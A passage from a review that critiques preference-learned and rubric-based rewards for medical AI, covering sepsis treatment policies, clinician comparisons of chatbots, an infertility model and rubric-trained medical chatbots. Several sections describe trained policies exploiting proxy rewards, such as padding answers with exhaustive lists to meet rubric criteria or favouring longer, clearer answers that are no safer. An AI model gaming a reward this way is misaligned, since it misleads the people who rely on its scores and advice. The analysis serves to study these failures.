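Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Weighted kappa averaged 0.910 between the language model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians, and the scores were identical in 72% and 74% of cases, respectively. On this evidence, the model scores discharge summaries much as clinicians do.

Part of that agreement comes from the scale itself. Scores 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. Suppose two raters agree on who died but otherwise pick at random among the remaining scores. If the summaries are spread evenly over the five scores, the variance of the scores is 2, and the average variance within the two groups, deaths and survivors, is 0.5. Kappa is then

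$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

With 15% deaths and most survivors scoring 4 or 5, it would still be about 0.7. The clinicians did better than these imaginary raters, who would give identical scores only 40% of the time in the even case, so the clinicians do agree about degrees of recovery. But 0.91 is much less impressive given that raters could reach 0.75 without any clinical judgement. On the relevance ratings, where no single fact determines the answer, kappa was 0.66 between model and clinician and 0.68 between clinicians.

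The clinicians also read the same summaries as the model, so the check can't detect a misleading summary. Whoever wrote a summary knew how the stay had ended, so outcome bias may have shaped the account of the care. If a summary presents an avoidable death as inevitable, the model and the clinicians will probably all give it a 2.

### From scores to doses

Tan and colleagues fitted the step rewards with a modified Bradley–Terry loss, in which $R$ is a stay's total reward:

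$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)^2\big]$$

$$w_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Here stay $i$ has the higher score, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two scores, and $\eta$ is the relevance rating. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 and relevance of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, while a pair with scores of 4 and 3 and relevance of 0.5 each gets 0.25. The margin $m_{ij}$ increases the required reward gap when the scores are further apart. The last term stops the rewards from growing without limit, which they could otherwise do because a stay that scores 5 always beats one that scores 3.

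The weight and the margin treat every one-point difference alike, so the difference between a sudden death and a slow one counts as much as the difference between a slow death and survival, which few doctors or patients would accept.

Before training the policy, Tan and colleagues clipped extreme step rewards and squeezed the rest into the range from −1 to 1 with the function $\tanh(r/c)$. This keeps the order of individual steps but can reverse the order of whole stays. With $c = 1$, a stay with step rewards of 3 and −1 totals 2.0 and ranks above a stay with rewards of 0.9 and 0.9, which totals 1.8. After squeezing, the totals are 0.23 and 1.43. Training may therefore optimize the policy for a somewhat different goal from the one the reward model learned from the pairs.

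The policy came from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of doses that clinicians rarely gave. Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings to train policies on three hand-made rewards, one based on survival alone, one on SOFA and lactate, and one on NEWS2. Differences between the policies should therefore come from the rewards.

### A reward that mostly separates deaths from survivals

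The learned reward rose with the language model's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.63 on stays held back from training. Tan and colleagues also correlated each reward with what happened to the patients:

| Reward | Death | Days without organ support (of 7) | Time to end of shock | Vasopressor dose | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
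| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home without help. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the language model's scores among the patients and trained again, no correlation exceeded 0.12 in absolute value, so the pattern comes from the summaries.

Much of what the reward model learned is which patients survived. Its reward has a rank correlation of −0.57 with death, close to the limit of about −0.62 for a score without ties when 15% of patients die. At −0.57, the reward ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died about 96% of the time.

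CN-PR does better than the hand-made rewards on recovery, but some of that advantage is circular. The language model's input included where each patient went after discharge, with instructions on how to interpret it. The input also showed who still needed dialysis, one of the three kinds of organ support in the second outcome. A reward trained on the model's scores should correlate with these outcomes even if it contains nothing useful about dosing.

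### Patients whose doctors happened to agree

To judge the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far the clinicians' doses were from each policy's advice. If the policy advises fluid level 1 and vasopressor level 0, and the clinician gives levels 4 and 4, the distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. They averaged this over each stay and tested whether a larger distance went with worse outcomes, adjusting for age, other illnesses and four measures of how ill the patient was at the start. The table gives the change in each outcome when the distance grows by one standard deviation:

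| Outcome | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of death | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Days without organ support | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours to end of shock | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | −4.2 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 61 | 18 | 17 | 32 | 15 |

A log odds of 0.48 means the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high. CN-PR matched the simpler rewards on deaths and had the strongest associations with recovery. Tan and colleagues conclude that agreement with CN-PR's policy is associated with faster recovery and lighter treatment.

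The last column is the most informative because it covers the random policy, which picks each of the 25 dose combinations equally often and uses no information about the patient. Tan and colleagues call its associations weak or inconsistent, yet patients whose treatment was further from its advice came out of shock four hours sooner, a difference far too large to be chance. The way distance is calculated suggests why. A patient who gets neither drug is on average 3.2 levels from a random choice, while a patient on middling doses of both is only 1.9 levels away. Distance from random advice therefore partly measures how lightly doctors treated the patient, and lightly treated patients tend to be less ill.

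The same effect favours any policy that recommends low doses. If a policy never treats anyone, the distance between its advice and the dose given is the size of the dose, so patients far from its advice are those who needed the most treatment. More of them would die, and they would spend more days on organ support and, by definition, receive more fluid. The policy could therefore do very well in the table despite being useless.

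CN-PR is less extreme, favouring minimal treatment for less ill patients and moderate fluid with some vasopressors for sicker ones. But its clearest advantages are on outcomes whose definitions include treatment. A day on vasopressors can't count as a day without organ support, and the study counts a patient as still in shock while vasopressors continue. CN-PR has no advantage on deaths, the only outcome that involves neither a dose nor the language model's reading of the discharge destination.

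The pattern held in a second database, of 4,404 patients treated in Amsterdam between 2003 and 2016. Tan and colleagues transferred a version of the reward model unchanged, and its correlation with death was −0.69. They then trained new policies on the Amsterdam patients, so the policy results test the reward, not the Boston policy. CN-PR again had the strongest associations with recovery and lighter treatment, but its association with death (0.54) was slightly weaker than the survival reward's (0.58). This time, distance from random advice was also associated with more deaths (0.24, compared with 0.31 for the NEWS2 policy). Because the researchers repeated the same test, validation in another hospital couldn't expose a weakness in the test itself.

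### A reward written as a formula

Designers can also skip preferences and write the reward directly. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models do most of this work. A model picked the measurements that matter for a disease, clinicians checked its choices and reasons, and the model then wrote the reward as computer code in a fixed form:

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

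$\Phi$ is high when the patient's measurements are recent and close to normal, $C$ is the cost of the treatment, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ were 1 and a patient's $\Phi$ went from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, the policy would earn the net improvement, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, less the cost of treatment. A policy can't collect reward by keeping a patient stable but ill. Xu and colleagues generated many such formulas and selected one by its correlation with three things: survival and stable organ function, how recent the measurements were, and improvement per unit of treatment.

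In 7,501 sepsis patients, Xu and colleagues estimated a value of −12.4 for the resulting policy and −54.5 for the clinicians, an improvement of 77%. A policy trained on a simple hand-made reward, the change in SOFA, reached −13.1, an improvement of 76%, and the two confidence intervals overlap. For sepsis, the elaborate formula did barely better than the simple one, although both did far better than a reward based on survival alone (−45.3). The estimates also depend on another reward, generated by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. This avoided scoring each policy by its own reward, but the improvements are still measured by a language model's criteria for good care.

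Xu and colleagues also tried using a language model to assign the rewards directly. Given a patient's whole record, including the outcome, the model divided 15 points for a survivor, or −15 for a death, among the steps it identified as decisive. The resulting policy did worse, at −17.9, and they conclude that language models are ill-suited to this role because they can't identify which decision caused the outcome.

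This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who share a co-author with Xu and colleagues, but the two methods use the model for different tasks. In CN-PR the model only judges how the whole stay went, and the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps. The data often don't determine how to divide it, as with the fluid and the vasopressor that patients always received together. Xu and colleagues' other concern, that a model shown the outcome will judge earlier steps by it, also applies to discharge summaries. Neither paper tests the other's method.

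### Preferences with an order of priority

A single score lets any loss on one goal be made up by a large enough gain on another. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, drop this assumption. Their method, LORI, fits several rewards in order of priority, and the second matters only when two options are nearly equal on the first. With two rewards,

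$$P(A \succ B) = P_1(A \succ B) + P_1(A \approx B)\,P_2(A \succ B)$$

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(r_i(A) - r_i(B) - \varepsilon_i)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that counts. LORI learns the rewards, their order and the thresholds from the preferences.

This model can represent some cyclic preferences, such as those of the doctor who ignores a two-point difference in survival between drugs but not a four-point one. A Bradley–Terry model would fit a compromise between the doctor's conflicting choices, while LORI could represent them as a rule with a threshold of about three points.

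Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy, with simulated experts who put an adequate white blood cell count first and a small tumour second. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, against 89.1% for a single reward function. The simulated experts preferred LORI's policy to the existing treatment in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy. The conditions were favourable because the experts answered according to the same model that LORI fits, and the existing treatment was random half the time.

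Their second example uses real decisions about who received 3,942 donated livers in the United States in 2019. They treated each allocation as a preference for the chosen patient over everyone else on the list, which gave about 2.45 million preferences. In a single reward function fitted to these preferences, one day of need (how much sooner a patient would die without a transplant) counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit (extra life from the transplant). LORI ranked need first, so if one patient's need was greater by more than about 65 days, no benefit to another patient could outweigh it.

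That matches the American system, which offers a liver to the sickest patient first and lets doctors decline it for a better match later. LORI recovered a known system's priorities from its decisions, which is good evidence that the method works but not that those priorities are right. Nobody asked doctors or patients to make comparisons.

### Surgical robots and disagreeing judges

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, trained a robot to cut tissue with an electrically heated tool. They generated clumsy movements in a simulator and ranked them without surgeons, using a programmed score that rises as the tool nears the point where two pieces of tissue join. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. A policy trained with that model succeeded in about 80% of simulated attempts, compared with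 almost 90% for a policy trained on the programmed score. On real beef muscle, the robot completed five of seven cuts. In the two failures, the camera images were unlike those in training and the tool stopped just short of the target.

Two features of this experiment would be worth copying in a hospital. Karimi and colleagues compared only movements that began from the same scene, so an easier start could not give a movement a higher ranking. Tan and colleagues could come closer to this by pairing patients who were equally ill at diagnosis. The second feature is that the robot practised in a simulator until the policy worked, so its reward model could be useful even though it predicted only 76–79% of new rankings on the cutting task.

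In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) study disagreement between patients and doctors. Their program predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed, from a community view and a physician's view of the same case. It blends the two with a weight $\alpha$, where 1 means community only. They simulated all 10,000 cases and both sets of judges. Community labels were plentiful but contained random errors, while physician labels were scarce and biased towards "will take it".

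The program learned the weight $\alpha$ from how well its predictions agreed with the two groups. The weight shifted toward the more reliable group, as intended, but often went almost all the way to 0 or 1. The predictions were most accurate with a weight between about 0.4 and 0.6, so even in this simple setting, pursuing agreement with the judges made them less accurate than they could have been. Templin and colleagues didn't train a treatment policy, so the size of the effect on patients is unknown.

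### Leaving the last choice to the doctor

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, collected no preferences at all. They rewarded survival only, and had the policy offer every treatment that was nearly as good as the best. The doctor or patient can then choose among them for reasons that the reward leaves out, such as side effects. A treatment $a$ stays on the list if

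$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best possible care from state $s$ and $\zeta$ is the acceptable loss. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of giving $a$ now if the doctor later always picks the worst treatment on the list. Without that precaution, several small losses in a row could add up to a large one. If the best value is 80 and $\zeta$ is 5%, a treatment needs at least 76.

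On records of 20,940 sepsis patients, a 5% margin allowed more than one treatment in half of the patient states. Most alternatives were similar doses, which makes sense, but in some states the list included both very high doses of the two drugs and no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that nothing made a difference. The records might just as well contain too few such patients to show a difference. A doctor shown both options would learn little from the advice.

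The reward has to cover less under this approach because the doctor uses their own judgement for the rest. The approach still can't correct a reward that ranks a harmful dose as nearly best or leaves a good treatment off the list.

### Judging a new policy from old records

All of these sepsis policies advise doses that many patients did not receive. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened, which they call off-policy evaluation. The basic method gives each recorded stay a weight,

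$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of the dose that the patient received and $\mu$ the clinicians'. Stays that the new policy would have made more likely count for more. If the policy always gives one particular dose in each state, a single departure from its advice makes the weight zero.

Few stays match the policy at every step. If clinicians agreed with the policy at 80% of steps, with each step independent of the others, they would agree at all 18 steps in only 1.8% of stays, or about 460 of Tan and colleagues' 25,370. Xu and colleagues' policy matched the clinicians' exact combination of doses at only 28% of steps among survivors. At that rate, fewer than one stay in a billion would match at all 18 steps.

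Tang and colleagues get round this by softening the policy, so that it chooses its recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose otherwise. More stays then carry some weight, but with 25 possible doses, one dose that differs from the recommendation still cuts a stay's weight by a factor of about 2,400. They also use a model of patients' future rewards to compensate for the missing stays, which introduces that model's errors.

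Their estimates show how badly this can go wrong. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, the clinicians' patients averaged 73.1, which corresponds to 13% deaths. The estimate for the best single-treatment policy was about 92, or 4% deaths. Taken literally, these estimates mean that different doses of two familiar treatments would prevent more than two-thirds of the deaths. The standard error was only 0.3, but it reflects chance variation, not mistakes in the method. Tang and colleagues warn about the limits of these estimates and say finding the best sepsis policy wasn't their aim.

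Confounding could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a drug has no effect and 40% of very ill patients and 10% of others die whatever dose they get. Doctors give a high dose to 80% of the very ill and 20% of the others. If the two groups are the same size, 34% of patients on the high dose die, compared with 16% on the low dose. A policy that always advises the low dose would seem to cut deaths from 25% to 16%. Adjusting for severity removes the error only if the records capture everything the doctors responded to. Tan and colleagues adjust for the patient's condition at the start, so a patient who worsens on the second day and then gets more drugs still makes the high dose look more dangerous.

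Evaluation is also a problem, because a policy trained on a reward will usually look good when judged by that same reward. Tan and colleagues therefore avoided off-policy evaluation, because their policies were trained on different rewards and none of those rewards could rank all the policies fairly. They used patient outcomes instead, although the language model had already used several of those outcomes to score the stays.

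### The AI Clinician and what came after

The dispute over such estimates became prominent with the AI Clinician. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their program sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and was rewarded when patients survived. They reported that the estimated value of the program's treatment choices was higher than that of clinicians' choices, and that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's recommendations.

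Both arguments have the weaknesses described above. In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that noisy estimates and confounding can make evaluations of a treatment policy misleading. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment.

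Part of the problem is how the actions are defined. Tan and colleagues divided the recorded fluid doses into levels by frequency, so their top level covers everything above 520 mL in four hours. Advice to give "level 4" could mean 600 mL or three litres, and the distance measure treats the two as identical. Yet it counts the difference between no fluid and 50 mL as a full level. On the advice of a critical care physician, Tang and colleagues instead replaced the AI Clinician's fluid levels with ones closer to practice, with boundaries at 500 mL, one litre and two litres.

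Eight years after the AI Clinician, the newest of these sepsis policies have still run only on stored records. The next steps Tan and colleagues name include simulation and silent deployment, in which the program produces advice for current patients but doctors don't see it. Silent deployment can reveal absurd recommendations and missing data before they do harm, but it can't show benefit because the advice doesn't affect any patient's dose. Showing benefit requires a trial that assigns the advice at random, which Templin and colleagues also propose for their method. Such a trial would need about 9,400 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%.

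## Clinicians' comparisons of medical language models

Clinicians can compare two written answers to a medical question without putting a patient at risk, so chatbots are easier to test than treatment policies. If the clinicians also rate each answer for safety, researchers can check whether the preferred answer is the safer one.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, did this with data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate medical chatbots. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The group's earlier abstract, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, reports 18,685 comparisons of 13 models, and the full paper has 26,804. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 or −2 as a failure, which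 means that the answer could mislead or was dangerous. The paper lists 12 of the models:

| Model | Preference score (Bradley–Terry) | Failed on harmlessness | Failed on accuracy | Tested on heart tracings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
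| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

The model that clinicians preferred most also failed most often on harmlessness. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash implies that clinicians would choose it in only 52% of direct comparisons, but it failed two and a half times as often as Gemini did.

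Across the 12 models, preference scores and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06. The paper's own figure gives −0.61, which doesn't fit the rates in its table. Twelve models are too few to establish whether the two are related, since a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 could produce a value near −0.06.

Clinicians also tested the models on different cases. The five models they tested on heart tracings (ECGs) have the five highest failure rates for accuracy. Of the ECG answers, 86.9% failed on accuracy and 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. The rate of failure on either measure was 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. No answer failed in general surgery, but clinicians rated only 41, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison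 of the models.

A model can have both a high preference score and a high failure rate without clinicians preferring harmful answers. If every model misreads nine ECGs out of ten, one can still win most of its comparisons because its errors are less serious. Bradley–Terry scores only measure models relative to each other, so they can't show whether the winner was good enough to use.

### When clinicians rated both answers

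A better test uses the 5,168 comparisons in which the clinician who chose an answer also rated both:

| Quality | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated two answers differently, they preferred the one they had rated less harmful 93% of the time and the one they had rated more accurate 97% of the time. This agreement between preferences and ratings is reassuring, but it may be partly artificial, because someone who has decided that an answer is better may rate it higher on everything.

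Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the ties. In 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no less harmful than the other, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any of the safety-related qualities. If two answers are equally safe, choosing the clearer one is reasonable. But a tie can also mean that both answers failed, and a reward model trained on such choices learns only to reward clarity.

To find out what drove the choices, Elhassan and colleagues predicted them from different sets of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, gave 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care gave a value near 0. All the features together gave 0.731.

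They conclude that surface features, in which they include completeness, matter slightly more than safety. "Surface" is a poor name for completeness, because an answer about chest pain that never mentions calling an ambulance is both incomplete and unsafe. Gringras, who built the medical safety test IatroBench, treats leaving out something the user needed to hear as a harm in itself.

The overlap between the two sets is more worrying. Because 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than 0.731, the sets must largely explain the same choices. Length, clarity and completeness alone give 80% of the full model's fit. A reward model could predict most new choices well without measuring whether the advice is safe, and a policy trained on it could get a higher reward by writing longer and clearer answers that are no safer.

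The preferred answers in MOOVE were longer on average. Among short answers, models' preference scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was 0.01. Harder cases may need longer answers. The harmlessness failure rates in this analysis range from 23% to 50%, higher than any model's overall rate in the table, so the analysis must use different data or a different calculation.

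Another study found a clearer link between preference and safety. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports a correlation of 0.64 between models' clinical safety and their rankings on LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The rankings account for about 41% of the variation in safety. The study avoids MOOVE's main weakness if every model answered the same cases, as is usual in such tests. But it uses the public's preferences on general questions rather than clinicians' preferences on medical ones.

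Elhassan and colleagues suggest correcting the rankings by reversing a clinician's preference when the clinician rated the other answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. This changes the ranks of several models. The correction can affect only about 6% of the comparisons with ratings, and it doesn't address ties in which both answers are dangerous.

### Matching the records and losing the doctors

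Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, found that doctors preferred the less accurate of two models. The study used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. A language model had to use a patient's history and test results to name the type of infertility and its likely causes, then choose a treatment, a drug regimen and a starting dose of hormones. It also had to explain its reasoning.

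Liu and colleagues compared four methods, all starting from the same medical model with 8 billion parameters. The first, supervised training, taught the model to imitate the recorded decisions, along with explanations that another language model had written from six worked examples curated by two physicians. The other three built on this supervised model. One used reinforcement learning, one used Direct Preference Optimization, and one only added written guidelines to the question.

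The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward measured agreement with the hospital's records:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The first three parts each scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The dose scored 1 if it was within 25 units of the recorded one, 0.5 if it was within 50 and 0 otherwise. The explanation did not count towards the score. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off had a weighted score of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6.

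Physicians then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where the answers came from. They saw the supervised model's answer, the reinforcement-trained model's answer and one based on the original physician's plan:

| | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained | Original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Average accuracy on the test set | 76.7% | 77.1% | |
| Rating for reasoning (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | |
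| Rating for feasibility (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | |
| Hallucinations | 18.6% | 15.0% | |

The physicians found more hallucinations (irrelevant or invented statements in the reasoning) in the supervised model's answers than in the reinforcement-trained model's, but they still chose the supervised model's answers about twice as often.

On a test set of about 820 patients with three decisions each, the gain in accuracy amounts to about 11 more matches out of 2,460, which could easily be chance. The reinforcement-trained model chose the recorded treatment more often but the recorded regimen less often. Liu and colleagues point out that several regimens can suit the same patient, so the reward may have penalised reasonable choices. The physicians' ratings also differed by only about a tenth of a point, which was just statistically significant, although the overall choice was much clearer.

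Liu and colleagues think that the reward drew the model towards correct final answers and let its explanations drift. This is plausible, and it fits the general pattern of a proxy that omits something people value. But this reward was not learned from expert comparisons, so the result doesn't show that a reward model trained on physicians' preferences would have the same problem. Such a model might have rewarded the explanations that the physicians liked.

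It is also unclear whether the physicians chose well. They may have preferred a plan because it was more workable, or because its style of explanation was more familiar. Data on pregnancy rates and complications would help to tell which, but the study has neither. The physicians were judging written answers rather than results, so the low score for the original plans doesn't show that the models make better decisions than doctors.

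### Preference pairs that no doctor judged

Liu and colleagues made the preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization without asking anyone to compare answers. They labelled the recorded answer as preferred and the supervised model's answer as rejected. In the blinded review, however, physicians chose the supervised model's answer more than twice as often as the recorded one (69% of the choices that went to either), so they might well have reversed many of the training labels.

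The training pairs differ from the reviewed cases because Liu and colleagues deliberately included many cases that were difficult for the supervised model. But in 300 of the 1,678 training cases, the model chose the same treatment and regimen as the record, and its answer still counted as the worse of the two.

The resulting model did badly on diagnosis. The share of its answers that included at least one recorded diagnosis fell from 87% to 41%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, because most of the text in a pair is the same and the few words that matter are hard to pick out. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study medical models that interpret images, argue that always using a fixed reference as the preferred answer steers training towards style instead of clinical correctness. That could have happened here too, because the two answers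 in those 300 cases differed mainly in their wording, explanation and dose.

The physicians never reviewed this model's answers, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to a model trained on preferences, even artificial ones.

### Scoring answers against written criteria

The main alternative to an overall comparison is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Two projects from 2026 used rubrics to train medical chatbots.

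Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, took hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the database that Tan and colleagues used for sepsis, and cut each one at a random point. A language model that could see the whole stay wrote a question about what to do next, a reference answer and a list of criteria. The model in training saw only the events before the cut. A language model then marked its answer against the criteria, and the reward was

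$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, from −10 for a dangerous mistake to +10 for an essential step, and the clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric gives 8, 5 and 2 points for three good steps and subtracts 10 for giving a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that includes all three steps and the drug scores (15 − 10)/15 = 0.33. A safe answer with only the two-point step scores 2/15 = 0.13, so the dangerous answer scores higher.

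Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, designed their reward to prevent this:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,1+\beta]}\big(S_1 + \alpha S_2\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

$S_1$ measures basic accuracy and completeness, $S_2$ counts extra merits such as empathy, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, an answer that is perfect apart from one violation scores 0, the same as a safe but worthless one, so good style can't make up for a dangerous error. Like the ordered rewards of Hüyük and colleagues, this scoring puts one goal, safety, strictly ahead of the others.

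ProMedical still uses pairwise comparisons, but for one criterion at a time. Geng and colleagues trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on judgements of which answer better meets a given criterion, then combined the model's scores using the formula.

Physicians did not write most of the criteria in either project. For ProMedical, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote them from templates that experts had designed. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the corrected examples went into the instructions for the next batch. In the end, 96.4% passed the experts' review. Another language model, GPT-4.1, labelled how well each answer met each criterion, and its labels matched experts' labels 93.2% of the time.

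For CLR-voyance, four physicians checked the criteria for 230 cases. They judged 89% of them suitable and changed fewer than 2%. But they could see the language model's reference answer as they worked, and the two family doctors changed and added nothing. People who start from a finished list may overlook what is missing.

The criteria in CLR-voyance also have outcome bias built in. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, and told the language model to base its reference answers on what the care team did next. This treats the team's decisions as right because the patient did well, so a better plan that the team didn't think of may earn few points.

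### Rubric scores and blinded choices

Nagar and colleagues tested their trained model in blinded comparisons with two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors. The second column shows its lead over each opponent in the average rubric score, where it reached 84.9%:

| Opponent | Lead in rubric score | Surgeons preferred CLR-voyance | Family doctors preferred CLR-voyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.1 points | 85.6% | 48.0% |
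| Qwen3-8B (its starting model) | 9.6 points | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 33.7 points | 94.2% | 82.2% |

In both groups, physicians preferred CLR-voyance more often when its lead in rubric score was larger, which supports the rubric. But with the same 7-point lead over GPT-5, surgeons overwhelmingly preferred CLR-voyance while family doctors had no clear preference. Ties count against CLR-voyance in these figures, so 48.0% doesn't mean that GPT-5 won more often. With two doctors in each group, the difference may reflect individuals rather than specialties.

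The training reward also accounts for only part of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the rubric score from 75.3% to 78.0%, and the rest of the gain came from merging the trained model with the one it started from. The physicians judged only the merged version.

On individual criteria, the language model that did the marking agreed with the physicians 77% of the time, a kappa of 0.42. Nagar and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but it is moderate on the scale they cite. The kappa between two physicians was 0.70. The physicians' total scores for each case correlated with the model's at only 0.48, although both used the same criteria. Therefore, even when physicians accept the criteria, much of the gap between rubric scores and their views comes from the marking.

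ProMedical reports higher agreement, but its licensed physicians marked answers against rubrics. They marked answers to 795 questions without seeing one another's marks and agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.88. The ProMedical reward model ranked pairs as the physicians did in 86.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. Because the physicians used the rubrics too, this measures how well the model applies the rubrics, not which answers the physicians would have preferred without them.

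The safety part of this test has only 230 pairs, and the reward model missed about 13% of the violations. A veto works only when the reward model detects the violation. Reinforcement learning could make the kinds of violation it misses more common, since they carry no penalty.

Geng and colleagues then used the reward model to train a chatbot, which scored 53.6 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. The same starting model scored 46.3 when trained on an existing set of medical preferences. This suggests that the more detailed labels work better, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may give an advantage to a method that trains on them.

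### Longer answers and missing criteria

CLR-voyance shows one sign that the policy may have exploited its rubric. The policy's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest advantage was in completeness, at 21 points. Most criteria give points for mentioning something, so a policy that lists every possible test will meet more of them, and it loses no points for unnecessary tests unless a criterion penalizes them. Nagar and colleagues accept that the reward encouraged exhaustive lists but see this as thoroughness rather than padding.

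The physicians disagreed about long lists. The surgeons welcomed them because missing something could be negligent. The family doctors wanted the answer first, and objected to exhaustive testing when resources are limited. Yet they had approved 94% of the criteria, more than the surgeons had. They could find almost every criterion reasonable and still dislike an answer written to meet as many criteria as possible.

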